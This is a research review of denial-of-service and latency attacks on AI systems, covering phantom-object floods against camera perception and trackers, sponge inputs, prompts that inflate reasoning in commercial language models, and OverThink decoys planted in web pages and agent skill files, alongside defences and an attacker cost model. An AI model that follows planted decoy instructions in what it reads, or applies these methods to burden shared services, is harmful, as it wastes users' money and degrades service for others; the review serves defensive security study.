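In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, Muller, Song and colleagues tested their DetStorm attack physically, using a projector to put the phantom objects into the real scene. An attacker can't project onto the sky or count on the scene staying the same, so they prepared patterns in advance for different surfaces, such as roads, cars and buildings. During the attack, a program divides live camera footage into these surfaces, looks up the pattern for each and joins the patterns into one projection. The method mainly assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector but knows nothing about the NMS software or the tracker.

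The attack increased the number of detected objects by 506 percent on average, a factor of about 6, and delayed the results by up to 8.1 seconds. In a simulation with Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, delays of 0.27 seconds or more caused collisions. Muller and colleagues also say the longest delay is about 260 times the maximum of earlier attacks. This ratio isn't an amplification factor, because it compares the delay with the 0.03 seconds they give for Daedalus, a different attack in a different experiment.

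A delay of 8.1 seconds is much longer than the 41 milliseconds that Xia and colleagues measured for DetStorm on a desktop card, and than the 500 milliseconds that the re-test concluded NMS stays below on graphics processors. Slower hardware may explain the gap, as may the tracker, which also has to process the phantom objects before the car can act. The re-test doesn't settle the matter because it left out DetStorm for lack of public code, although the DetStorm paper gives an address for the code. Monteuuis, who led the re-test, is also one of DetStorm's authors.

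### When phantom objects reach the tracker

SlowTrack fills the tracker's memory with phantom objects, which the tracker loses and then finds again just before it would have deleted them. On average, the attack slowed tracking by a factor of 453.8 and the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28.4. The pipeline slowdown was 2.9 times that of earlier attacks. Ma and colleagues also tested the attack on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. The simulated car crashed in about 95 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent under earlier attacks.

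Another team, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), has since measured a much smaller slowdown. To test a defence in *TrackShield*, they ran SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful board for robots and vehicles. The average number of objects in the tracker's memory rose from about 20 to 1,678, and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.9 milliseconds, a factor of 43. The whole pipeline took about 4.5 times as long as normal, which is still enough to miss every 50-millisecond deadline but is less than a sixth of the pipeline slowdown first reported. Hardware, software and video all affect this number, so the gap doesn't show that either measurement is wrong.

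The attack was also easy to notice in this test because the tracker's accuracy score fell from 57 to 1. The score penalises missed objects, invented objects and objects mistaken for one another.

Some newer detectors have no NMS at all. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 learn during training to propose only one box per object, and RT-DETR always makes 300 predictions, however many objects the picture contains. An attack on NMS has nothing to slow down in these models. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, tested whether an attacker could use them to overload the tracker instead. Their attack minimises

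$$-\sum_i w_i \;-\; \lambda\big(\mathrm{Var}_w(b_x)+\mathrm{Var}_w(b_y)\big)$$

where $w_i$ is close to 1 if prediction $i$ is confident enough to count as an object and close to 0 otherwise. The second term measures how widely the centres of these objects, $(b_x, b_y)$, spread over the picture. Without it, the phantoms might gather in one place, where the tracker could take them for a single object. For RT-DETR, the researchers replaced the first term with one that pushes every prediction above the threshold.

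They prepared one fixed pattern for each combination of detector and limit on visible changes, and applied it to driving video not used in training. A faint pattern could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, and a strong one by at most 32. The table shows how much longer the detector and tracker together took on the Jetson AGX Orin.

| Detector | ByteTrack, faint | ByteTrack, strong | OC-SORT, faint | OC-SORT, strong |
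|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 1.47 | 6.90 | 2.11 | 13.54 |
| YOLO26 | 1.18 | 3.10 | 1.37 | 5.09 |
| RT-DETR | 1.09 | 1.90 | 1.11 | 2.19 |

The detectors' running time never changed by more than 1 percent, so all the extra time came from the trackers. Neither of these trackers missed a 33-millisecond deadline with the faint pattern, but YOLOv10 and OC-SORT missed it on every frame with the strong one.

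A long step of fixed duration elsewhere in the pipeline can hide the slowdown the attack causes. BoT-SORT, another tracker, first estimates how the camera has moved, which takes the same time whatever the detector finds. The same attack detections multiplied tracking time by 1.23 with this step on and by 3.08 with it off. Running the detector and tracker in parallel on successive frames can also hide the slowdown, until the tracker takes longer than the detector and so sets the frame rate.

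These results only partly support the idea that specialised attacks work in few places. An objective that depends on NMS became useless when designers removed NMS. The broader method of flooding a later stage with phantom objects still worked on three detectors and several trackers, but the attacker needed full access to each detector and a separate pattern for each one.

### What knowledge of a pipeline buys

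Trackers are only one example of a stage whose work depends on an earlier model. In a traffic-monitoring system, a detector may send every person to a face recogniser and every car to a licence-plate reader. In one such system, reading a plate takes about 332 billion operations and recognising a face takes about 10 billion, so an attacker who knows this would try to create phantom cars instead of phantom people.

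AESOP automates that choice. It estimates how much an attack could increase the work along each path through the pipeline, then searches for an image change that sends as many phantom objects as possible down the most vulnerable path. Its developers compared it with Overload, Phantom Sponges and SlowTrack on five pipelines. Every attack used the same images and the same limit on visible changes, and had full access to the detector.

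In the grey-box tests, the attacker knew how the pipeline was connected and how many resources each part typically uses, but not the detector's weights. The attacker made the attack images using a medium-sized YOLOv5 model, while the target used either a larger YOLOv5 or a small YOLOv8. The table gives the factors for operations.

| Pipeline | Best single-model attack, white-box | AESOP, white-box | AESOP, grey-box, YOLOv5 | AESOP, grey-box, YOLOv8 |
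|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring | 103 | 329 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Wildlife cameras | 22 | 2,028 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Smart home | 7.5 | 870 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Expressway cameras | 117 | 2,407 | 16 | 58 |
| Missing-child alerts | 112 | 622 | 13 | 7.3 |

For expressway cameras, attackers who had the detector's weights but ignored the rest of the pipeline reached a factor of 117. Those who had the weights and also knew the pipeline reached 2,407, while those who knew the pipeline but lacked the weights reached at most 58.

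That last number understates the grey-box attack's effect, because the factors have different baselines. Against the larger YOLOv5, the attack on the expressway pipeline added about 917 billion operations per image, while the best white-box attack on a single model added 672 billion. The factor was only 16 because YOLOv5 needs more computation on normal images. The grey-box attack added more operations than the best single-model white-box attack in three of the five pipelines on YOLOv5, but in none on YOLOv8. Knowing the pipeline can therefore partly make up for not having the target's weights, if the surrogate is closely related to the target.

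The transferred AESOP images produced only 4 to 65 detections that went on to later models. That is far too few to slow NMS, but enough to cause a lot of work if each one triggers a compute-heavy model. This transfer is therefore consistent with the re-test of NMS attacks, which found no transfer between YOLO models.

*AESOP* describes the gap between 117 and 2,407 as "attributable entirely to where the attack is directed", but its own tests suggest that this is too strong. Removing the step that picks a path lowered the factor for wildlife cameras only from 2,029 to 1,915, still far above the 22 of the best single-model attack. For traffic monitoring, the factor fell from 983 to 412. Without that step, the attack still targeted the kinds of object that the pipeline passes on. Knowing which objects those are may matter more than knowing which path uses the most resources, and some of the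 gap may come from a better method of creating phantom objects.

The most damaging path also depends on whether damage is measured in operations or latency. In the traffic pipeline, phantom cars multiplied operations by 983 and latency by 87. Phantom people, the path that AESOP rejected, multiplied operations by only 336 but latency by 305, because the many small face-recognition jobs ran largely one after another.

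Latency rose much less in the two pipelines that end in a large language model, by a factor of 2 in the smart home and 4.9 for missing-child alerts. The attack barely affected the language model, which took up most of the normal running time. The operation counts for these pipelines evidently leave out the language model. The reported count for the smart-home system is only 3.25 billion operations on a normal input, whereas a 70-billion-parameter model, the size used in these experiments, performs around 140 billion for each token. The factors of 870 and 622 would be much smaller if they covered the whole system.

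For wildlife cameras, latency rose by a factor of 419 with full access and by a factor of 19 or 3.5, depending on the detector, without access to the weights. All these figures come from pipelines with untrained models, which limits what they show about real systems, so the researchers also built a traffic pipeline from trained models, with RT-DETR as the detector. Under constant attack, it processed 0.006 images per second instead of 0.578. Requiring more confident detections barely helped, and handling plates in batches raised the rate only to 0.018. Limiting the queues between models restored the speed, but the system then discarded 96.7 percent of its detections.

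### Other people's requests on a shared server

A service that runs a language model usually processes many requests together and adds new ones as others finish. For every token in a conversation, the server keeps intermediate results in memory called the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. When this memory is full, new requests have to wait, and the server may also interrupt a running request and finish it later.

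Fill and Squeeze, an attack that Gu and colleagues describe in their survey, exploits both effects. The attacker fills the cache so that requests get stuck behind one another, then forces the server to interrupt requests repeatedly. Without access to the model, the attacker made the wait for the first token of an answer 20 to 280 times as long. In the configurations tested, attacks that only lengthened the output did less harm and cost the attacker more.

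The output limit therefore doesn't reliably cap the damage to a shared service. It limits how long one answer can take, but other users' waiting time depends on the total load and on how the server schedules its work. The attack requires expertise about the scheduler but no access to the model's weights. Because different models can share a scheduler, it may apply more widely than an attack on one model's weights. The reported factors are specific to particular server configurations.

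### Defences that change the ceiling

TrackShield applies admission caps inside the tracker, the component that SlowTrack overloads. ByteTrack matches detections to known objects in three rounds, first the confident detections, then the doubtful ones and finally the objects it hasn't yet confirmed. Capping only the first round would leave the others open to attack, so TrackShield limits the number of objects and detections entering each round, with limits just high enough for 99 percent of normal frames. It also monitors the tracker's memory for unusual growth. If it finds any, it first restricts the creation of new objects and then deletes recent or poorly matched ones.

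Under SlowTrack, the caps alone reduced tracking time from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds, and the full defence reduced it to 6.3. The amplification factor for tracking fell from 43 to 3.9 with the caps and to 1.9 with the full defence. The share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100 to 0.7 percent. On normal video, the defence took about a millisecond per frame and lowered the accuracy score by about one point, but the most aggressive setting cut that score from 57 to 15.

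The caps limit only the computation that comes after them. One version of BoT-SORT compares the appearance of every detection before matching. Under attack, tracking still took 10.94 seconds with TrackShield in place, including 10.85 seconds comparing appearances. TrackShield also doesn't repair the tracking errors the attack causes, and its developers tested it only with images optimised against an undefended system. Gu led both the TrackShield work and the survey that criticises output caps, so the best evidence so far for admission caps comes from a researcher who proposes them.

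Capping the number of detections passed from the detector to the tracker would also limit the appearance comparisons. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues tried this against TrackFlood. With RT-DETR, a cap of ten detections per frame reduced the slowdown from 8 to 1 percent but let through only 42 percent of normal detections. With YOLO26, which reports fewer objects, the same cap reduced the slowdown from 17 to 10 percent and let through 95 percent of normal detections.

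Hardware-aware training takes another approach and teaches the detector to propose fewer phantom objects. In *Can't Slow me Down*, the researchers first calculate how many boxes the hardware can handle in time. If $n$ boxes enter NMS, the condition is

$$\alpha\,\frac{n^2}{S} + \beta\,\frac{n}{B} < T - T_{\text{network}}$$

where $S$ is the speed at which the graphics processor compares boxes, $B$ is the speed of data transfer between the graphics processor and the main processor, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the set-up. The right-hand side is the time left in each frame after the network has run. If a frame may take 33 milliseconds and the network needs 20, for example, both terms together have to stay below 13.

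They then train the detector on attacked images, focusing on the background, where phantom objects appear most easily. On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second, cutting the time per frame from about 77 to 23 milliseconds. The detector needs no admission cap, so it has no fixed limit beyond which it discards real objects. But a stronger or different attack might still produce more boxes than the hardware can handle.

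The two terms also explain why a faster processor doesn't remove the problem. On small boards, comparing the boxes takes most of the time, so extra cores help. On desktop cards, the comparisons are quick, and most of the delay comes from moving data between the two processors. Cloud users share this transfer capacity, so a limit on boxes that is safe on an idle machine may be too high on a busy one.

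## Tests against live services

A company that sells access to a model usually keeps its weights, hardware and scheduling software private. An outsider can do little more than send inputs, read the answers and time them. Even so, attacks on services that generate text have often been strong, and some needed very little skill. This suggests that high potency does not require close knowledge of the target.

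### Microsoft's translator

In their 2020 work on sponge examples, Shumailov and colleagues attacked Microsoft Azure's translation service with no knowledge of its design. They used the same genetic search as in the laboratory and scored each string by how long the service took to respond. The slowest strings raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000.

Every input was 50 characters long, so longer inputs can't explain the increase in translation time. The researchers sent one request at a time, which kept their own requests from queuing behind one another, and used a server on the same continent. They ran the search four times in a row and found strings that took far longer to translate each time.

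Network delay probably doesn't explain the result either. The researchers recorded both the time on their own server and the time Azure reported. The baseline of one millisecond is very short for a round trip to a distant data centre, so it presumably comes from Azure's clock. If the 6 seconds do too, they don't include network delay.

Caching is harder to rule out. A service that stores recent translations can return the translation of a repeated sentence almost at once, and the researchers suspected a cache because strings that had been slow became fast later in the search. A cache hindered the attack, which had to keep finding new strings. But if the translations of the normal sentences were also cached, the 1 millisecond measured for them is the time for a lookup, not a translation. If a fresh translation took 100 milliseconds, the slowdown factor would be 60.

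A factor of 60 would be closer to the laboratory results, where the same method raised the energy use of some language models about 30-fold. Longer outputs explain part of the gap, since some 50-character inputs produced translations of thousands of characters. If a normal translation is also about 50 characters, a 5,000-character output is 100 times longer, which still leaves a factor of 60 to explain. The 6-second delay is more informative than the ratio because a user would notice it whatever the baseline was.

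This test is evidence that effective attacks, at least on text generators, don't require a detailed understanding of the prediction pipeline. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues write that they do, in the same introduction that cites the test. The attacker needed about 200,000 paid queries and a way to time the responses, but didn't have to understand why some strings were slow. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, accordingly treats access to a public interface as possibly sufficient.

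### Prompts that call for long answers

Later attacks on language models use readable requests instead of odd strings. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced AutoDoS, which uses one language model to divide a broad question into many sub-questions and then asks the target to answer each in detail. AutoDoS uses other models to simulate the target, judge its answers and revise the instructions.

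AutoDoS made GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, produce answers averaging 16,384 tokens, which was the output limit. It did this without access to the model's weights. Five simpler ways of asking for long output produced answers averaging between 112 and 3,395 tokens.

The paper's best-known figure, a 250-fold increase in latency, comes from a simulated server running the open model Ministral, not from a commercial service. A Llama model took almost exactly as long under attack, but this was only a 104-fold increase because its normal requests took more than twice as long as Ministral's.

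Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested their attack, *ExtendAttack*, on OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini through the company's official interface. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. The attack replaces some of a question's characters with number codes, so the model has to decode the question before it can answer. The table shows o3's average response length.

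| Task | Normal tokens | Tokens under attack | Extra tokens | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 2024 | 7,407 | 11,041 | 3,634 | 1.5 |
| Competition mathematics, 2025 | 10,469 | 12,619 | 2,150 | 1.2 |
| Short programming tasks | 757 | 1,928 | 1,171 | 2.5 |
| Programming with libraries | 1,526 | 3,088 | 1,562 | 2.0 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise the highest factor, which comes from the task where the attack added the fewest tokens. Accuracy barely changed, falling by one or two questions out of 30 on each mathematics test and rising slightly on the programming tasks. The attack is weak compared with AutoDoS, but a short program can prepare it without querying the target.

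### Puzzles for reasoning models

ReasoningBomb takes far more preparation. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write short puzzles that cause long reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Running each puzzle on a target to score it would take longer as the puzzles improved, so they trained a predictor that estimates the reasoning length from an open model's internal values after that model has read the puzzle. Given two puzzles, the predictor picked the one that caused longer reasoning about 71 percent of the time, even for a second open model it hadn't been trained on.

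They then sent the puzzles to ten models, three of them commercial. The table gives the average number of tokens each commercial model wrote, including its reasoning. ReasoningBomb has three versions with different limits on prompt length. The last row gives the best result for each model.

| Input | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 401 | 1,232 | 781 |
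| Everyday reasoning question | 4,253 | 1,505 | 2,411 |
| Competition mathematics | 9,591 | 2,222 | 11,534 |
| AutoDoS | 32,285 | 8,460 | 18,684 |
| OverThink | 10,754 | 11,301 | 5,415 |
| Puzzles from an untrained model | 20,465 | 6,400 | 15,949 |
| ReasoningBomb, best version | 28,137 | 9,746 | 21,646 |

Liu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb makes models produce 6 to 7 times as many tokens as normal queries do. This figure is an average over all ten models, and its baseline is the mean of the two easier question sets. The most potent version produces about 16 times as many tokens as the factual questions alone and about 4 times as many as the everyday reasoning questions. On the commercial models, the ratio ranges from 1.9 for Gemini compared with competition mathematics to 70 for Claude compared with factual questions.

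The commercial results come from few inputs, because the researchers used only a tenth of each larger set to avoid burdening the services. This left 15 puzzles for each version of ReasoningBomb, three competition mathematics problems and one everyday reasoning question. They ran each input three times.

The row for the untrained model is the most relevant to expertise. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model with no special training, write difficult puzzles. Those puzzles produced 66 to 74 percent as many tokens as the best version of ReasoningBomb. Training an attacker model therefore increased potency, but an attacker could get most of the effect without it. AutoDoS did better than ReasoningBomb on Claude, and OverThink, an attack described below, did better on GPT-5.

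The training didn't make the puzzles harder to detect. In a test on an open model, a filter for unusual text combined with GPT-4o as a judge flagged 1.6 percent of ReasoningBomb's puzzles, the same share of the untrained model's, and every AutoDoS prompt.

### Output length divided by prompt length

Liu and colleagues also report an "amplification ratio" of 286.7, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the prompt. This differs from an amplification factor as defined here because it doesn't compare the attack with a normal request. An ordinary ten-word question that receives a 500-word answer has a ratio of 50. In their tests, the ratio was 36 for ordinary factual questions and 97 for competition problems.

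The ratio can also change while the work stays nearly the same. The version of ReasoningBomb with the shortest prompts averaged 17,096 output tokens and had a ratio of 287, while the version with the longest prompts averaged 17,570 and had a ratio of 47. The longer prompts caused slightly more work per request, but the ratio makes them look about six times weaker.

Liu and colleagues calculate the provider's cost by adding the prompt, reasoning and answer tokens and multiplying the total by a price per token. By this formula, if two prompts both drive the model to its output limit, the longer one costs the provider more, yet they argue that the shortest prompts cost the most. The ratio is useful to an attacker whose main constraint is how much text they can send, but that is rarely the main constraint on a subscription that counts messages.

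### Problems hidden in what the model reads

In *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), the attacker places a decoy problem in a web page, document or code repository that the model reads while working for someone else, so the attacker doesn't need to send the model anything. The accompanying text gives the model a plausible reason to solve the problem. The model solves it in its hidden reasoning, then answers the user's question more or less as usual.

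Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so problems that people find hard aren't necessarily the best decoys. Kumar and colleagues think models reason longest when a task has many small steps that they can check and redo.

One general-purpose decoy increased reasoning tokens in tests on nine models, most of them commercial. It multiplied them by 3 to 13 on FreshQA, a set of factual questions that came with long web pages, and by 13 to 46 on SQuAD, whose questions came with short passages. OpenAI's o1 had the highest factor on SQuAD, 46, compared with 13 on FreshQA. With the decoy, it used about as many reasoning tokens on SQuAD (7,400) as on FreshQA (7,200). The factors differ because it normally used only 160 tokens on SQuAD and 570 on FreshQA.

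The bill would rise by a smaller factor than the amount of reasoning, because the customer also pays for input tokens. In Kumar and colleagues' example prices, an output token of GPT-5.5 Pro costs 4.5 times as much as an input token. At that ratio, the cost of the o1 requests would rise by a factor of about 4 on FreshQA, which uses about 7,300 input tokens per question, and about 34 on SQuAD.

Skill made OverThink much more effective. On GPT-5, a general decoy multiplied the amount of reasoning by 6.4. Writing the decoy to fit the page raised the factor to 24, and improving the general decoy by automated search raised it to 21. Doing both raised it to 28, so either method alone gave most of the combined gain.

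The decoys also transferred between models. A decoy developed on o1 itself multiplied o1's reasoning by 18.1. One developed on the open model DeepSeek-R1 multiplied it by 11.4, about 61 percent of the increase, while one developed on o1-mini produced only 11 percent of the increase. An attacker may therefore do better to develop decoys on a capable open model than on a smaller model from the target's own family.

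Other teams have had mixed results with OverThink. Zhu and colleagues found that it lengthened o3's responses by only 4 to 26%, although it made o3-mini write 11 times as much on short programming tasks. They suggest that highly capable models recognise the decoy and dismiss it. That can't be the whole explanation, because OverThink worked on the newer GPT-5 in tests by Kumar and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues also found that ReasoningBomb increased o1's reasoning by only about a fifth. Each team got its best results with its own attack, and the rival attacks may have done worse because they were used in a setting their designers didn't have in mind.

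### Coding agents and the models of 2026

A later revision of *OverThink* includes several 2026 models. Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in 90 small software projects and gave the projects to coding agents, which read and write files on their own. The decoys worked best in a skill file, which holds instructions for a particular kind of task. Reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 4.3 in Codex running GPT-5.4, 2.8 in Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, and 12.7 in OpenCode running the open model Kimi K2.6. The abstract gives a maximum of 17, which doesn't match the table of results. The finished programs still passed all their tests.

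Counting only reasoning tokens can understate the damage. Decoys outside skill files raised Claude Code's reasoning by factors of only 1.1 and 1.4, so Kumar and colleagues describe it as almost unaffected by them, but its other output more than doubled in both cases. The agents sometimes wrote extra files to solve the decoy, and the customer pays for those tokens too.

The revision also covers Anthropic's Sonnet 5, whose reasoning rose by a factor of 1.5 when an image contained distracting material, and Fable 5, released in June 2026. Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, 2.3 times as many as Claude 3.7 from early 2025. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but a model that reasons longer about everything would also use more tokens under attack. The evidence is better for OpenAI's models. o3-mini and GPT-5 normally used about the same number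 of tokens on FreshQA, and the attack increased token use by a factor of 4 for o3-mini and 6 for GPT-5. None of these studies covers the commercial models released in the autumn of 2026.

### A commercial vision service

Live tests on images are much rarer. Steal Now and Attack Later, the black-box attack that assembles image fragments that detectors mistake for objects, targeted a commercial vision service, among others. But phantom objects in the service's output don't show that the service slowed down. When Xia and colleagues attacked a newer detector on a desktop graphics card, NMS took only about 5 milliseconds, a delay that ordinary variation in network traffic could easily hide.

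A sparsity attack would be even harder to confirm from outside, since its only effect might be to change the provider's energy use by a few percent. None of these studies tried one on a live service, so they can't show whether specialised attacks are more potent than sparsity attacks on the same service. The live tests do show that potent attacks on text generators can require little expertise.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

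If a service charges by the token, attackers who send it puzzles that require a lot of computation can still occupy its computers, but they pay for the tokens. Under a flat monthly fee, the provider bears the cost. Liu and colleagues assume a flat-fee subscription that limits the number of messages but not the computation behind each one, and an attacker who spreads the puzzles over several accounts.

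Under per-token billing, OverThink can run up charges for whoever runs the assistant that reads the poisoned page, while the attacker pays nothing per request. Kumar and colleagues give a price of 50 dollars per million output tokens for Fable 5. At that price, 3,900 reasoning tokens cost about 20 cents, which adds up to about 200 dollars for every thousand times an assistant reads the page.

An output limit caps the loss per request. Liu and colleagues measured its effect on their own server, where one request in ten was a ReasoningBomb puzzle. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the puzzles took 64 percent of the computing time and the server handled half as many ordinary requests as before. With a limit of about 4,000, the puzzles took 27 percent and the number of ordinary requests fell by 28 percent. The server processed one request at a time, whereas commercial services usually process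 many together, so the exact percentages may differ there. A customer can also end up paying for an empty answer if the model reaches the limit while still reasoning.

### Real attacks and official guidance

No confirmed case of a real adversary using one of these attacks on a live service appears to be public, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Long reasoning about a malicious puzzle looks much like reasoning about a hard question, and a provider that noticed an attack might not announce it. An attack might also raise costs without causing a visible failure. Gu and colleagues stress that whether an attack causes an outage depends on the system's spare capacity, time limits and fallback plans as well as on the amplification factor.

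Security organisations have nevertheless listed the risk. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, includes "Unbounded Consumption" in its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models. According to Liu and colleagues, the entry covers excessive use of a model that leads to denial of service, poorer service or financial loss. This could include a plain flood of requests, so the entry isn't evidence that anyone has used specially crafted prompts. The sponge examples in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US research organisation, came from research rather than an incident. Shumailov and colleagues worked with Microsoft to add them after the translator test.

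*Securing AI Systems* recommends stopping any request that exceeds a set time or energy limit and returning an error. This suits a translator, because a 50-character sentence does not need thousands of characters of output. It is harder to apply to a reasoning model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 401 tokens on factual questions and 9,591 on competition mathematics, so a limit high enough for a typical competition problem also lets an attacker use about 24 times as many tokens as a factual question needs.

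## What attacks cost to prepare, and how attackers would choose

Some attacks on live text services needed little skill, but a few examples can't show whether specialised attacks generally take more expertise than sparsity attacks. Researchers could measure this by giving people with different training the same target and recording who slows it down and how long they take. No published study of latency attacks seems to have done this, and the available proxies each measure something other than skill.

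### Stand-ins for expertise

Methods for assessing risk mostly consider what an attacker can access. With *FRAME* (2025), a framework for rating threats to machine-learning systems, the owner answers questions such as how easily an attacker could compromise the training data or change the model's parameters. A novice and a specialist with the same access would get the same rating. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) ranks access to the deployed model file as the hardest capability for an attacker to obtain, and surrogate data as an easy one. But if an operator deploys an unmodified open model, attackers can download the same file.

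Brachemi Meftah and colleagues consider knowledge of the pipeline necessary, and that knowledge is closer to expertise. But they also point out that attackers can adapt many existing attacks on accuracy by changing the objective. Someone who already knows how to make a classifier give wrong answers may only have to learn which quantity to increase.

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), an earlier survey of attacks on accuracy, found that most strong attacks were also complex, a pattern like the one claimed for latency attacks. The survey rates each attack with up to three stars for strength and up to three for complexity. Simple geometric changes to an image were an exception, rated strong but not complex. However, the complexity score partly reflects the number of computational steps, and a program with many steps can still be easy to run.

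*RMF* (2024), another risk framework, measures the attacker's effort by running time, hardware use and number of attack steps. Its developers found no consistent way to put these on one scale, so they report effort separately from damage.

The number of queries an attack needs matters because a cloud service charges for each one and may stop answering a sender who makes suspiciously many, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020). The attack on Microsoft's translator took about 200,000 queries. Gu and colleagues report that GateDrain, which makes a device send more images to a shared cloud model, needed at most 31 observations per image. Each observation showed where the system had processed the image. A low number can mean that the attacker searched cleverly or that the target was easy.

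Published code lets people repeat an attack that they couldn't have devised. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list 18 inference-time attacks besides the original sponge examples, and mark 12 of them as having public code. Eleven of those 12 are specialised. The list is now out of date on Overload, which it marks as having no public code, because Monteuuis and colleagues later re-tested Overload as one of four attacks with public code. Devising a specialised attack may well take more expertise than devising a sparsity attack, but many specialised attacks have public code, so only the first attacker needs that expertise. Later attackers still need some skill to adapt the code to a new model or pipeline.

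### Reported preparation costs

Gu and colleagues ask researchers to separate the one-off effort of developing an attack from the effort of each attempt, and to count failed attempts. They consider reporting effort alongside effect the most useful habit the field lacks. Most papers report only the damage to the victim, so the table covers only a handful of attacks. Müller and Quiring timed the three kinds of sparsity image, *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* is the source for spiking networks, and Gu and colleagues collected the other figures.

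| Attack | Reported cost | When the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly uniform images | Practically no computing time | For each image |
| Photographs picked from a collection | 0.6 to 8 seconds per chosen image | Once per collection |
| Sponge images, genetic or gradient method | 23 to 136 minutes per image | For each image |
| DeepSloth | About 2 milliseconds per input | For each input |
| Engorgio, on LLaMA-7B | About 165 seconds on one H100 | Once per reusable prompt |
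| Spiking networks, separate changes | 1.1 seconds to 4 minutes per input on an A100 | For each input |
| Spiking networks, one mask | About a minute on an A100 | Once |
| Steal Now and Attack Later | Under 1 dollar per example | For each example, after collecting reusable parts |

These figures don't show that specialised attacks take more computation. Both the slowest attacks in the table and the fastest are sparsity attacks, and DeepSloth, which is specialised, takes milliseconds. The networks and processors differ, but the attack times vary by far more than a faster chip could explain.

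Computing time is also cheap. If each of these processors costs 3 dollars an hour to rent, an Engorgio prompt costs about 14 cents and the slowest sponge image less than 7 dollars. A specialist's time would cost much more, and none of the computing times include it. Some also leave out part of the search. The times for spiking networks cover only the search up to the best input the program found, but an attacker would have to keep searching to know it was the best.

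The computation needed for each use can rule out an attack that otherwise looks practical. The four-minute figure is the time needed to alter one 1.45-second recording of a hand gesture. To alter every recording as it arrives, an attacker would need about 166 A100 processors for a single sensor. If each processor draws 300 watts, the attacker uses about 72,000 joules per recording to waste an estimated 0.013 joules on the victim's chip. The single mask needs at most a few microseconds per input, but it adds far less work to the victim's chip.

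### A simple model of the choice

Suppose that an attack fits the target with probability $p$, adds a cost of $h$ to the victim each time it succeeds, and costs the attacker $k$ per use and $c$ to prepare. Over $n$ uses, its expected value to the attacker is

$$V = n\,(p\,h - k) - c$$

If a normal request costs the operator $m$, the harm is $h = m(A-1)$, where $A$ is the amplification factor for that cost. Only the extra cost counts as harm, since the operator would have paid $m$ anyway. All amounts are in dollars. In this model, the attacker values a dollar of damage at a dollar, but real attackers may value it very differently.

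These figures are illustrative. A normal request costs the operator 1 cent. A specialised attack multiplies that cost by 5 and costs 500 dollars to prepare, mostly for skilled work. A sparsity attack multiplies it by 1.15 and costs 5 dollars to prepare. Each use is free for the attacker. If the attacker knows the target, each attack has a 90 percent chance of fitting it. In a mixed fleet, where many different systems receive the same input, the specialised attack fits only 10 percent of them, while the sparsity attack still fits 90 percent.

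| Number of uses | Specialised, known target | Specialised, mixed fleet | Sparsity, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −$464 | −$496 | −$4 |
| 10,000 | −$140 | −$460 | $9 |
| 100,000 | $3,100 | −$100 | $130 |
| 1,000,000 | $35,500 | $3,500 | $1,345 |

Against the known target, neither attack is worth preparing for fewer than about 3,700 uses. The sparsity attack is better from there to about 14,300 uses, and the specialised attack is better beyond that. Against the mixed fleet, the specialised attack becomes better at about 187,000 uses.

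More generally, with free uses, the specialised attack (subscript $s$) beats the sparsity attack (subscript $g$) when

$$\frac{p_s}{p_g} > \frac{h_g}{h_s} + \frac{c_s - c_g}{n\,p_g\,h_s}$$

The last term shrinks as the number of uses grows. With these inputs, a specialised attack that an attacker can repeat indefinitely has to fit only 3.75 percent as many systems as the sparsity attack, so high potency can make up for a very narrow reach.

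It is generous to assume that the sparsity attack works on 90 percent of the fleet, because the attack needs chips that skip individual zero activations. If only 10 percent of the fleet has such chips, the sparsity attack becomes worthwhile at about 33,000 uses instead of 3,700, and the specialised attack overtakes it at about 129,000.

A small cost per use hurts the weaker attack most. The sparsity attack adds an expected 0.135 cents of damage per use, so at any scale it costs the attacker more than the damage it does if each use costs more than that. An attacker who pays the full 1 cent for every request should never choose it. At that price, the specialised attack would still do an expected 3.6 cents of damage for each cent spent.

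Access can matter more than either cost. Suppose the attacker can't inspect the known target and has to send inputs made on a surrogate. If the factor falls from 5 to 1.2, the level DeepSloth kept in its weaker transfer test, the specialised attack in the example overtakes the sparsity attack only after 1.1 million uses.

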